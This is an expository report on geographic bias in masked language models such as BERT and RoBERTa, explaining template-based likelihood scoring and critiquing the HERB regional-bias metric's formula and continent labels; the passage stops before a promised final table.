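# Geographic Bias in Masked Language Models: How BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT Associate Places with Human Traits

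## Masked language models and what counts as geographic bias

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill in words missing from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. RoBERTa, ALBERT and a related model, BART, followed in 2019. These models learn from text that often mentions countries, cities and continents, and they pick up whatever tends to appear near each name, including capitals and rivers but also poverty, violence, cleverness or honesty. Researchers have used the term "geographic bias" for several quite different faults that arise in this process.

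### Filling in a missing country

Take the sentence "The poorest country in the world is ___." A masked language model reads the whole sentence and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for the blank, which depends on all the words around it. From that vector it derives a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. During training the correct word is available, since the blank comes from an ordinary sentence with a word covered up, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity small:

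−log P(hidden word | rest of the sentence)

Nobody has to label anything, so the procedure can run over billions of words.

Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, gave BERT this sentence. It predicted China, India and Brazil, whereas the poorest countries by income per head were Burundi and Somalia. Training rewards the model for predicting the word most likely to have filled the gap, given the text it has seen, so truth matters only to the extent that the text makes true sentences likely. The same applies to a sentence such as "People in Burundi are ___", which may have no true answer.

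Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the positions in each text for prediction. They replaced most of these with a special mask symbol, but put a random word in a tenth of them and left another tenth unchanged, because the mask symbol doesn't appear in the real text the model is later used on. Unlike the GPT family, which predicts each word from the words before it, BERT can give a probability for any word in a sentence based on all the other words in it. This makes it convenient for measuring how strongly the model associates a place name with an adjective.

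Models read text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word or a piece of one. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so common words get one each, while words that are rare in the training text are more likely to be split. For example, "Andorra" becomes "And" plus "orra". Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* that the vocabulary includes London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Because a blank takes only one token, BERT cannot answer an ordinary fill-in question with "Andorra".

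### From filling gaps to sorting texts

Pre-training a masked language model to fill in gaps produces a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a particular task, and hardly anyone uses the model for gap-filling itself.

Suppose a website wants to detect hate speech. Its engineers take a pre-trained BERT, add one small output layer, and train the result on posts that people have already marked as hateful or harmless. BERT places a special symbol in front of every text, and the final vector for that symbol, C, stands for the text as a whole. The new layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each label:

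P(label) = softmax(C Wᵀ)

Softmax is the function that turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the smaller version of BERT, C has 768 numbers, so a detector with two labels adds 1,536 weights to a model that already has 110 million. Fine-tuning adjusts the old parameters along with the new ones. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their results can be replicated by fine-tuning the pre-trained model for an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised processors. This method is still standard, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same added layer as a "classification head".

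These proportions are why pre-training matters. Almost everything in the detector was there before it was trained on any labelled posts. If pre-training associated a country's name with violence, the detector starts with that association, and training on the labelled posts may weaken it, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Examining the pre-trained model is not enough to tell which will happen, so this has to be tested by experiment.

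### The four models

BERT is an encoder, so it turns text into vectors and has no component for writing text. Google trained it on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. It was trained both to fill in masked words and to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document.

RoBERTa is BERT trained differently. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, chose new words to mask each time a text was repeated in training, and increased the training text from 16 to more than 160 gigabytes, much of it news articles and web pages.

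*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much smaller relative of BERT. All its layers share one set of parameters and its table of token vectors is smaller, so the base version has 12 million parameters, compared with 108 million for the matching BERT. Instead of BERT's second task, ALBERT was trained to predict whether two consecutive passages were in the right order.

BART is a denoising encoder-decoder rather than a pure masked language model. Its encoder reads a damaged text, and its decoder writes out the original from left to right. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) damaged the text by shuffling its sentences and replacing each selected span of words with a single mask symbol, so the model also had to predict how many words were missing.

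This report includes BART because *HERB* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the central study of regional bias in masked language models, measured it alongside BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. BART's word probabilities come from a different kind of training, so its scores are less directly comparable with those of the three encoders than the encoders' scores are with each other.

### Why models from 2018 to 2020 still matter

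The AI systems that most people know in 2026 generate text, but encoders do a great deal of less visible work. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, call them "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing). They list classification, finding names in text, re-ranking search results, and computing the vectors by which a search system matches documents to a query. Such a system runs its encoder on every document and every query, which favours a small, fast model. Their company builds encoders, so they have a reason to be enthusiastic, but *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, also finds encoders "still the right choice" where the input is bounded and the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score. In experiments, *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared encoders with text-generating models trained on the same data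 and found that the masked-word objective worked better for classification and retrieval, while next-word prediction worked better for generation.

Google's guide to the ranking systems behind Search includes BERT, which it describes as a system for understanding how combinations of words express different meanings. The guide is undated, but it lists retired systems separately, and BERT is not among them.

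The other case is moderation. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, an entry in the public work tracker of the foundation behind Wikipedia, covers a BERT-based model that detects bad edits to Wikidata, the foundation's shared database of facts. Engineers set it up for testing on the foundation's model-hosting service in November 2025, and the entry specifies a limit of 200,000 requests an hour. A model with the same architecture scores Wikipedia edits in many languages. According to a Phabricator notice, the foundation planned to offer this second model in Automoderator, its automatic moderation tool, from 19 November.

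Newer encoders such as ModernBERT and mmBERT train on far more text than the four models here, so a score measured on the RoBERTa of 2019 is weak evidence of how a particular newer model links a given country with a given trait. Results from the older models are more informative about how encoders learn such links, because the training objective is largely the same. *UltraBERT* (2026) observes that recent encoders inherited masked-word prediction, and even the share of words to hide, from the BERT era.

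### Three meanings of geographic bias

Li and colleagues define regional bias as stereotypes based on where people live or come from. On this view, a model is biased when it associates a place with a human trait. In one of their examples, RoBERTa gives the sentence "People in [region] are bald" a low likelihood for many European countries and a high one for some others, including the United Kingdom, with little factual basis for the difference. Baldness is a fairly harmless trait, but the same procedure works with words for intelligence or morality, where such differences are more serious.

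Other researchers test whether models represent some places worse than others, regardless of what the models associate with the people there. Decoupes and colleagues test whether a model can name the country when given a city, and whether cities that are close together on the map also have vectors that are close together. Zhou and colleagues test whether every country name gets the same number of tokens, whether the countries' vectors are distinct from one another, and whether the model can produce each name when it is the right answer. BERT's failure to produce "Burundi" is a fault of this kind, since it does not involve associating Burundians with any trait.

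Geographic bias can also mean that a finished classifier changes its output when a place is mentioned. Li and colleagues added "I am from Mexico" or "I am from USA" to the start of the same posts and ran them through a hate-speech detector. The Mexican version generally raised the probability of a "hate" verdict more than the American one did. They ran a similar test on film reviews with the sentence "The cast is from [region]", which describes people the writer is discussing, whereas "I am from" identifies the writer. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, criticise research on racial bias for blurring a similar distinction, between bias expressed in a text and bias against the text's author.

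Distinguishing these meanings matters because a model can have one fault without the others. It may predict a country's location correctly and still associate its people with aggression. A classifier may be built on a model with many stereotypes, yet after fine-tuning its output may not depend on place names at all. Fixing one fault may even worsen another, since extra training text about a neglected country could make its name easier to predict but also introduce new stereotypes. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they used "bias" for a wide range of behaviours, often without explaining who is harmed or how.

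### Representational and allocative harm

Their own account of who is harmed uses an older distinction between representational and allocative harms. A *representational harm* occurs when a system portrays a social group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. An *allocative harm* (they write "allocational") occurs when an automated system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between groups.

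Later work has defined the first of these more precisely. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) divide the behaviour behind it into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. They define stereotyping as treating the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else. It need not be hostile, so a flattering link between a country and physical strength would count. Erasure is harder to define because it is often an absence. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) define it as a de-emphasis of some target, compared with an alternative output that would do less to reproduce an unjust pattern. They add that anyone identifying erasure must say what knowledge the output was supposed to reflect. Leaving a country out of a summary is not erasure if the source document never mentioned it. BERT's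 answer about the poorest country is a better candidate, since it is supposed to reflect a fact about the world and the countries left out are poor.

It is debatable whether an association inside an encoder is already a harm. Zhou and colleagues take this view of poor representation at least, describing BERT's failure to distinguish well between the vectors of low-income countries as a representational harm. Corvi and colleagues, who have text-generating systems in mind, reserve the word "harm" for the effects of a system's outputs in the world. A fine-tuned encoder normally outputs a label or a search ranking, and no user reads the sentence "People in [region] are stupid". The narrower usage therefore seems safer for these models. Under that usage, a high probability for such a sentence is evidence of a risk, and harm depends on whether the association influences labels or rankings that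 affect people.

Evidence about that last step is scarce. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) suggests capability fairness as a stand-in that is easier to test. Under this standard, a model should perform equally well across groups unless a difference is justified. A hate-speech detector that flags harmless posts more often when they mention Uganda than when they mention Ireland fails that test, even if no one has lost an account because of it.

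## Turning a sentence about a place into a score

To measure how strongly a model associates a place with a trait, researchers usually write a sentence that links the two and compute how probable it is under the model. They call a fixed sentence with slots a template. For HERB, Li and colleagues use only one:

*People in [region] are [description].*

They fill the slots with every combination of place and descriptive word, convert each sentence into a number, and list the numbers for each place. Later steps combine these lists into scores for continents and whole models, so any distortion at this stage affects every later score.

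### The places and the words

The places are continents, countries and cities from geonamescache, a Python package of geographical names. A "country" here is whatever the package puts one level above a city, which need not be a sovereign state. The 112 descriptive words cover five topics:

| Topic | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 20 | nurse, librarian, architect, warrior |
| Intelligence | 25 | clever, logical, shrewd, inventive |
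| Appearance | 25 | bald, gorgeous, plump, weak |
| Strength | 23 | powerful, timid, loser, command |
| Morality | 19 | honest, treacherous, punctual, narrow-minded |

The words for intelligence, appearance and strength come from Chaloner and Maldonado's 2019 study of gender bias in word embeddings (vectors that each represent one word). The occupations come from Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 study of the same subject, and the morality words from Shahid and colleagues' 2020 research on moral bias in news. Li and colleagues then adjusted the lists to make the topics similar in size.

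Much of the list therefore began as a tool for detecting gender stereotypes. The first ten occupations, from "homemaker" to "housekeeper", are stereotypically female, and most of the other ten, from "maestro" to "magician", are stereotypically male. The appearance words include "voluptuous" and "blushing". The list omits "poor", "violent", "lazy" and "criminal", which are common in prejudice against foreigners. It also has no "stupid" or any other clearly unfavourable word for intelligence, so a stereotype of stupidity could show up only as low scores for words such as "clever".

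"Weak" and "strong" appear under both appearance and strength, so the 112 entries contain 110 distinct words. The duplicates produce identical sentences and scores, so each of these two words counts twice when HERB compares countries. This makes little difference among 112 entries, but it matters more if someone removes the appearance words to measure their contribution, because "weak" and "strong" stay in the list under strength.

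Grammar is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues say they modified the adjectives to match the template, but about 30 of the 112 entries still don't fit it. All the occupations are singular, which gives "People in Peru are nurse", and the strength list includes the verbs "command", "assert" and "succeed". The same errors occur for every country, so part of their effect should cancel when HERB compares countries. But *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019), which tested BERT for gender and racial stereotypes, found that ungrammatical sentences got low probabilities. This made the probabilities vary widely and the results less reliable, so Kurita and colleagues rewrote their sentences to avoid it.

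Errors that affect only some countries don't cancel. For example, the template has no "the", so it produces "People in United Kingdom are honest" but a grammatical sentence for France.

### From a sentence to a vector

Li and colleagues compute the likelihood of a sentence S as the average log-probability of its tokens:

f(S) = (1/|S|) Σₜ log P(wₜ | S; θ)

Here |S| is the number of tokens, wₜ is the token at position t, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The logarithm of a probability is zero if the token is certain and negative otherwise, so a score closer to zero means a more likely sentence. No token is masked, so the condition after the vertical bar is the whole sentence S, including wₜ itself.

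Take "People in Norway are honest.", which has six tokens if the full stop counts as one. Suppose (all the numbers in this example are invented) that a model gives a probability of 0.98 to "People", 0.90 to "Norway", 0.81 to "honest" and 0.99 to each of the other three. The natural logarithms are −0.020, −0.105, −0.211 and three times −0.010. They add up to −0.366, and dividing by six gives −0.061, or about −0.06. Repeating this for two countries and three words might give:

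| | honest | clever | weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Peru | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Each row is a vector. The next step scales it to length one, by dividing it by the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

v(r) = v′(r) / ‖v′(r)‖, where v′(r) = (f(S₁), …, f(Sₙ))

The length is √(0.06² + 0.06² + 0.07²) = 0.11 for both Norway and Peru. The scaled vectors are (−0.545, −0.545, −0.636) for Norway and (−0.636, −0.545, −0.545) for Peru. The distance between them is √(0.091² + 0² + 0.091²), about 0.129. HERB does the same with 112 entries per place, and Li and colleagues call the result a descriptive vector. HERB computes its score from the distances between these vectors.

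Scaling removes differences in overall size, so doubling every score for Peru would not change its descriptive vector. However, the probability of the place name itself also contributes to the score of every sentence about that place. Scaling doesn't remove this contribution because it is added to the scores rather than multiplied with them.

Suppose that Bhutan has the same probabilities as Norway for all three traits, but that the model gives "Bhutan" a probability of 0.67 and "Norway" 0.90. Each of Bhutan's scores is then 0.05 lower than Norway's, at −0.11, −0.11 and −0.12. The scaled vector is (−0.560, −0.560, −0.611), which is 0.033 from Norway's, or a quarter of the distance between Norway and Peru. HERB does not correct for differences in name probability, so some of the distance between two real countries may reflect how well the model recovers their names.

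### Hiding one token at a time

The usual way to score a sentence with a masked language model hides each token in turn. Multiplying the predictions for successive words gives the probability of a sentence under GPT-2, but not under BERT, which also uses the words that follow. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore used the pseudo-log-likelihood:

PLL(S) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | S without wₜ; θ)

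A six-token sentence requires six copies, each with a different token masked. The resulting score works well in practice, although it is not a true log-probability of the sentence. Salazar and colleagues used it to choose between candidate transcriptions from a speech recogniser, and BERT did better at this than a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on more text.

Li and colleagues instead use the unmasked formula, which Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) proposed in *Unmasking the Mask* as All Unmasked Likelihood. Kaneko and Bollegala object to masking partly because many words can sensibly fill a blank, as in "The chess player was ___". They tested BERT on StereoSet, a dataset in which each sentence has a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical ending. When they masked the ending, BERT predicted one of the two only 2% of the time, and they argue that small differences between two improbable endings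 are a poor basis for measuring bias. With nothing masked, BERT recovered the words 92% of the time.

A model's ability to recover a word it has just read is unsurprising and, by itself, is little evidence of bias. If the model copied every token with a probability of one, all the scores would be zero. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that it instead predicts each token from a compressed representation of the sentence, which loses some information. Salazar and colleagues suggest that unmasked scores also carry information because BERT's training leaves some of the positions it has to predict unmasked, so the model learns to some extent to judge visible words by their context.

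Both teams tested whether unmasked scores depend on context. When Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words of the StereoSet sentences, BERT's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, which simple copying would not explain. In the speech experiment, unmasked BERT scores reduced the recogniser's word error rate from 7.2% to 5.8%, but masked scores from the same model reduced it to 4.4%. Masking was clearly better, at least for judging whether a sentence is natural.

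For stereotypes, the evidence favours the unmasked score. Kaneko and Bollegala give an example from StereoSet in which people from Morocco are described as "thieves", "kind" or, as a nonsensical control, "pizza". With the last word masked, BERT's scores were −12.87 for "thieves", −11.41 for "kind" and −12.40 for "pizza", so it rated "pizza" as more likely than "thieves". A version of the unmasked score that weights tokens by the attention they receive put "pizza" last, at −0.13, against −0.07 for "thieves" and −0.06 for "kind". On a second dataset, CrowS-Pairs, the unmasked scores also agreed better with human judgements of which sentence pairs express a bias.

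These tests only measured which of two similar sentences scores higher. HERB also uses the sizes of the scores, as coordinates of a vector, and compares sentences about different places. A score can be good at ranking "thieves" against "kind" even if its exact value means little, so this evidence only partly supports HERB's use of the formula.

### Frequent names and split names

Kaneko and Bollegala's other main criticism is that masked scores favour common words. To isolate this effect, they masked every token of each CrowS-Pairs sentence, so that its content could not affect the score. RoBERTa still scored the stereotypical version higher in 65% of the pairs about advantaged groups and 37% of those about disadvantaged groups, whose names are rarer in training text. With nothing masked, the figures were 51% and 64%. The gap shrank from 28 points to 13, and it also shrank for BERT and ALBERT.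 The remaining gap may reflect real stereotypes, so it is hard to tell how much of the frequency effect is left. Because place names differ enormously in frequency, it would be unwise to assume that their scores are free of this effect.

Names of several tokens distort the score in a different way. In an example from Salazar and colleagues, GPT-2 gives "San Francisco" a log-probability of −8.7, mostly because few texts start with "San". RoBERTa's pseudo-log-likelihood for the name is only −1.0, because "San" is almost certain when "Francisco" is visible. They regard this as an advantage, since a natural phrase doesn't get a low score just for being rare.

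Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, argue that predicting each token with all the others visible inflates the scores of words split into several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", each easy to guess from the other two, so the word gets a high score even where it is unexpected. In their main test set, sentences with more tokens tended to get higher scores, though one would expect longer sentences to be less probable. Their correction masks the later pieces of a word along with the piece being predicted. For "Andorra", it would hide both pieces when predicting "And" and only "orra" when predicting "orra". With the correction, longer sentences scored lower on average, and rare words scored lower than common ones more consistently.

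HERB can't use this correction because it doesn't mask anything. All the pieces of "Andorra" are visible while the model predicts each of them. An extra piece that the model recovers with near certainty adds almost nothing to the sum of the logarithms but increases the number of tokens the sum is divided by. In the Norway example, a seventh piece with a probability close to one would change the score from −0.061 to −0.052. Scaling the vector to length one removes most of this effect, since the extra piece shrinks all of a country's scores by a similar factor. If the model recovers the extra pieces badly, they distort the scores in the same way as in the Bhutan example.

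### Dividing by the popularity of the name

Kurita and colleagues deal with frequent names directly. Their method, which they developed for gender, compares the probability of a word in two sentences. To find out how strongly BERT associates "he" with programming, they mask "he" in "he is a programmer" and read off its probability, p_target. They then mask "programmer" too and read off the probability of "he" again, p_prior. The association is

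log (p_target / p_prior)

*Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (Ahn and Oh, 2021) applies this normalised probability to country names, in sentences such as "People from ___ are [attribute]". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "France" has a probability of 0.020 in "People from ___ are sailors" and 0.040 when "sailors" is hidden as well, while "Malta" has 0.004 and 0.001. France is five times as likely as Malta to fill the blank before "are sailors", mostly because people write about France more often. But the word "sailors" halves the probability of France and quadruples that of Malta, so the associations are −0.69 for France and +1.39 for Malta.

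A correction of this sort would also close the gap between Norway's and Bhutan's scores in the earlier example, since it would subtract what each country's name contributes regardless of the trait. It works less well for very rare names. If a trait raises a name's probability from a prior of one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the name gets a higher association score than Malta, even though the model would almost never predict it in either sentence.

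Names that are split into several tokens remain difficult to score. Kurita and colleagues mostly avoided them by using common words such as "he", "she" and "women". When they ran an older test based on lists of names, only five of its African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. Limiting a study of countries to single-token names would exclude many of the places most likely to suffer from poor representation. Ahn and Oh instead insert one mask for each token of the name and multiply the probabilities. With two masks, the model can infer that the name has two tokens, which rules out single-token names such as France and favors every two-token name. Dividing by the prior, which uses the same number of masks, should cancel much of this advantage.

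### How much depends on the wording

All these methods require somebody to choose the words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited works on measuring bias. Seven of those works had reused lists from earlier bias research, as Li and colleagues did. Antoniak and Mimno then compared several lists meant to represent women by measuring how close each was to unpleasant words in embeddings trained on book reviews. The lists gave consistent results for reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely for history and biography. These embeddings gave each word one fixed vector. Antoniak and Mimno expect their findings to extend to models like BERT, but did not test this. Li and colleagues cite the study and tried replacing the words in one topic at a time, which changed ALBERT's overall score only slightly.

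They did not try replacing the template, and the evidence on templates is more worrying. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took Kurita and colleagues' measure and their template "[target] is [attribute]", and computed the share of traits that RoBERTa associates more with male words than with female ones. They then reworded the template while keeping its meaning similar:

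| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| [target] is [attribute] | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| [target] was [attribute] | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| [target] can be described as [attribute] | 6.09% | 2.74% |

Changing "is" to "was" can make a model that seems to favour women seem to favour men instead. Dividing by the prior didn't prevent this. Wording also affects tests other than gap-filling. For a sentiment classifier, 13 of 40 reworded templates changed whether it appeared biased, or in which direction.

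The table may exaggerate the instability somewhat. Positive and negative traits moved together, which suggests that the new wording mainly shifted the overall balance between male and female words and did less to change which traits go with which gender. The percentages count only whether each trait scores above or below zero, so a modest shift in all the scores could change the sign of most of them. In HERB, a shift that affected all of a country's scores equally would have a milder effect, like the one in the Bhutan example. A rewording that changed the order of the traits would have a larger effect, but there is no evidence on how often that happens with place names. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that one short template may not cover every way of identifying where someone is from.

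The simplest remedy is to use more templates. Ahn and Oh wrote ten with the same meaning, five singular and five plural, and their Categorical Bias score averages over them. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, used real tweets instead of invented sentences. They took 8,891 tweets, replaced mentions of people with common names from different countries, and compared the pseudo-log-likelihoods of versions of the same tweet. This keeps the rest of the wording constant within each comparison while varying it naturally between comparisons. However, a personal name is only an indirect sign of nationality, and researchers can't use real tweets to test a chosen trait such as honesty for every country.

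## Which continents score highest, and what the score measures

HERB uses the distances between descriptive vectors, each holding a model's 112 likelihoods for one place. Li and colleagues report that North America has the most regional bias in all four models, followed by South America and Oceania. This ranking comes mostly from the score's arithmetic, which gives higher values to continents with few countries. Three columns in the results table also appear to be mislabelled.

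### Sparseness

Sparseness is the average distance between the descriptive vectors of the places in a group. For a group R of n places, it is

c(R) = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ ‖v(r) − v(s)‖

The sum runs over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of places r and s, so the fraction in front turns it into an average. In the invented example of Norway, Peru and Bhutan, the three distances are 0.129, 0.102 and 0.033, so a region made up of these countries would have a sparseness of 0.088.

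This measure is based on the idea that a biased model scores the places within a region inconsistently. That is plausible for many words on the list, since it is hard to think of a fact that would justify linking honesty more with one country's people than with their neighbours. But sparseness does not measure which places the model links with a trait. If Norway and Peru exchanged all their scores, the model would link honesty with Peruvians instead of Norwegians, and the sparseness would still be 0.088.

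Sparseness reflects how much a model's associations differ between a continent's countries, not how negative they are. If a model gave every African country exactly the same scores, with very low ones for "honest" and "clever", Africa's sparseness would be zero. It would be high if the model linked half of the countries with courage and the other half with wisdom, although both associations are flattering.

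### From cities to the whole Earth

Li and colleagues wanted a large region's score to reflect the places inside it. In their baldness example, RoBERTa gives a low likelihood for "Europe" but a high one for the United Kingdom, so a measure based only on the word "Europe" would miss the association with the United Kingdom.

There is also evidence that the models group countries by continent. In a plot of the vectors that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT compute for country names alone, countries on the same continent are close to each other. The plot was made with UMAP, which reduces long vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. This is good evidence that the models have learned some geography, though a model could learn which countries are neighbours without learning any stereotypes about them.

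HERB works upwards from cities to countries, continents and the Earth. A city has no sub-regions, so its score is the distance between its descriptive vector and the average vector of all the cities in its country. A city gets a low score if the model associates it with much the same traits as the country's other cities.

For a country, the first step is to mix some information about its cities into its own vector:

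V(r) = v(r) + α ∘ v̄

Here v(r) is the vector from sentences that name the country, v̄ is the average of its cities' vectors, and α is a list of 112 weights, one for each descriptive word. The symbol ∘ means that each entry of v̄ is multiplied by the matching weight. The weights come from a softmax:

αᵢ = exp(cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ)

The quantity cᵢ is the sparseness of the cities on word i alone, so the words on which the cities differ most get the largest weights.

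The second step computes the country's score from the distances between its n cities:

C(r) = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ w(s,t) · ‖V(s) − V(t)‖

The sum runs over all pairs of cities s and t. For a city, V is simply its descriptive vector. Each pair has a weight, which is again a softmax:

w(s,t) = exp(C(s) + C(t)) / Σ exp(C(s′) + C(t′))

The denominator sums over all pairs, so the weights add up to one. A pair counts for more if its two places have high scores.

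The same two steps then give each continent a score based on its countries, and the Earth a score based on its continents. The Earth's score is the model's overall HERB score. Li and colleagues call this version C_w.

A second version, C_z, replaces the weights with

z(s,t) = exp(f(s) + f(t)) / Σ exp(f(s′) + f(t′))

where f(s) is the likelihood of the place's name on its own, without a sentence around it. In this version, places whose names the model recovers easily have more influence. The scores of the sub-regions no longer affect the weights, so the hierarchy enters only through the combined vectors.

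### The continent results

The table gives the C_w scores under the continent names that Li and colleagues used. They multiplied all the scores by 1,000 to make them readable, so BERT's unscaled score for North America is 0.0003185.

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | Oceania | South America | North America | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0227 | 0.0283 | 0.0245 | 0.0445 | 0.1061 | 0.3185 | 2.3223 |
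| ALBERT | 0.0322 | 0.0371 | 0.0372 | 0.0703 | 0.1827 | 0.5152 | 3.3045 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0437 | 0.0354 | 0.0391 | 0.0848 | 0.2109 | 0.5048 | 3.2274 |
| BART | 0.0073 | 0.0094 | 0.0069 | 0.0138 | 0.0329 | 0.1153 | 0.5732 |

North America's score under BERT is 14 times Africa's. All four models rank the same three continents highest, in the same order, even though their training objectives differ and two of them learned from much more text than the other two. The order of the remaining three continents varies, with Africa lowest for BERT and ALBERT, Asia for RoBERTa, and Europe for BART.

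Changing the weights barely changes the continents' scores. With C_z, BERT's score for North America is 0.3205 instead of 0.3185, and its score for Africa is still 0.0227. Li and colleagues conclude that the combined vectors matter more than the choice of weights. Only BART's overall score changes much, rising from 0.5732 to 0.8653.

To check whether the hierarchy was useful, they also computed flat scores, which treat all regions as on the same level and use the plain sparseness of each group. They did not multiply these scores by 1,000.

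| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | Oceania | South America | North America | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0416 | 0.0427 | 0.0439 | 0.0479 | 0.0448 | 0.0413 | 0.0454 |
| ALBERT | 0.0690 | 0.0723 | 0.0747 | 0.0713 | 0.0743 | 0.0775 | 0.0743 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0987 | 0.1038 | 0.1022 | 0.0804 | 0.0895 | 0.1001 | 0.0995 |
| BART | 0.0218 | 0.0166 | 0.0181 | 0.0189 | 0.0347 | 0.0168 | 0.0187 |

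North America has lost its lead and now has the lowest score of the six continents for BERT, where all scores lie between 0.0413 and 0.0479. The highest-scoring continent also differs by model: Oceania for BERT, North America for ALBERT, Asia for RoBERTa and South America for BART.

Li and colleagues treat this disagreement as a weakness of the flat score. They think the models no longer rank the continents alike because the flat score removes the information about groups, which they consider crucial. But agreement between models supports HERB only if it comes from the models. It could also come from a part of the formula that is the same for all of them, such as the number of countries in each continent.

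### Dividing by the number of pairs twice

The following calculation is not in Li and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their printed formulas and results.

In the formula for C(r), the weights of all the pairs add up to one, so the weighted sum of the distances is already an average. The formula then divides this average by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Either the weights or the division alone would give an average, but using both makes a region's score fall steeply as its number of sub-regions grows.

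If a continent has four countries, all 0.04 apart, it has six pairs, each with a weight of one sixth, so the weighted sum is 0.04. Dividing by six gives a score of 0.0067. A continent with ten countries, also 0.04 apart, has 45 pairs and a score of 0.0009. The model is equally inconsistent across countries in both continents, but the one with fewer countries scores more than seven times as high.

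The same thing happens to countries. If a country has two listed cities, its score is the full distance between them, but if it has 100, its score is the average distance divided by 4,950. The printed formula is undefined for a country with one listed city, because there are no pairs and it would divide by zero.

The weights are nearly equal when the places' scores are small. BERT's scores for the continents, for example, run from 0.00002 to 0.0003, and the exponential of the sum of any two such scores is within 0.1% of 1. The weights may differ more for countries with only two or three cities. Whatever the weights are, they add up to one, so the second division remains.

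The lower levels also contribute little to the combined vector. The 112 weights in α add up to one, so they average 1/112, or about 0.009. They hardly vary, because two places can't differ on one word by more than the distance between their whole vectors. For the countries of a continent, that distance averages less than 0.05 under BERT, so the exponentials in the softmax lie between 1 and about 1.05. A continent's combined vector is therefore its own vector plus about 1% of its countries' average. The same is true of countries and their cities, unless the cities are much further apart.

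To a close approximation, a continent's HERB score is therefore

C(continent) ≈ (average distance between its countries) / (number of pairs of countries)

Cities have almost no effect on the HERB score. Its numerator measures nearly the same thing as the flat score, and its denominator is the same for every model. This would explain why the four models agree on the top three continents under HERB but not under the flat score.

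### Three labels that appear to be wrong

One objection to this explanation is that North America scores far above South America and Oceania in the table. It has more countries than either, so the extra division should make its score lower than theirs.

OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, groups countries and territories into continents by their two-letter ISO country codes. It lists 57 in Africa, 54 in Asia, 52 in Europe, 41 in North America, 25 in Oceania and 15 in South America. The counts in geonamescache, the package that supplied HERB's places, may differ by a few, but probably not enough to change the order. A list from Buffalo State, a university in New York, includes only sovereign states and has the same order for the last three continents: 23 in North America, 14 in Oceania and 12 in South America.

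North America has 41 countries, which make 820 pairs. If BERT's score of 0.0003185 for North America were right, these countries would be 0.261 apart on average. By the same calculation, the average distance would be 0.013 for Oceania and 0.011 for South America. These distances cannot be right, because the flat scores give an average between 0.041 and 0.048 for all three continents.

The flat scores also give an estimate of the number of countries behind each column, without an outside list. Dividing BERT's flat score by its HERB score gives the approximate number of country pairs, which is about 130 for the column labelled North America, 422 for South America and 1,076 for Oceania. These correspond to 17, 30 and 47 countries, which are much closer to the real numbers for South America, Oceania and North America, respectively, than to those for the continents named in the table.

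The order of the columns suggests how this could have happened. The geonamescache package draws on GeoNames, a free database of place names, whose documentation lists the continents as Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, Oceania, South America and Antarctica. HERB's table has Africa, Asia, Europe, Oceania, South America and North America. If a program printed the scores in GeoNames's order and someone then added labels in the table's order, only the last three columns would be mislabelled. The scores labelled "Oceania" would belong to North America, those labelled "South America" to Oceania, and those labelled "North America" to South America.

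This is very likely but not certain. The conference version of the paper by Li and colleagues has the same labels. Running their released code and printing each continent's name beside its score would show whether it is true. The flat table's columns are in the same order, so its last three labels may be wrong too.

With the labels corrected, multiplying each score by the number of pairs undoes the extra division and gives the average distance between a continent's countries. The next table shows the results using OpenAlex's counts.

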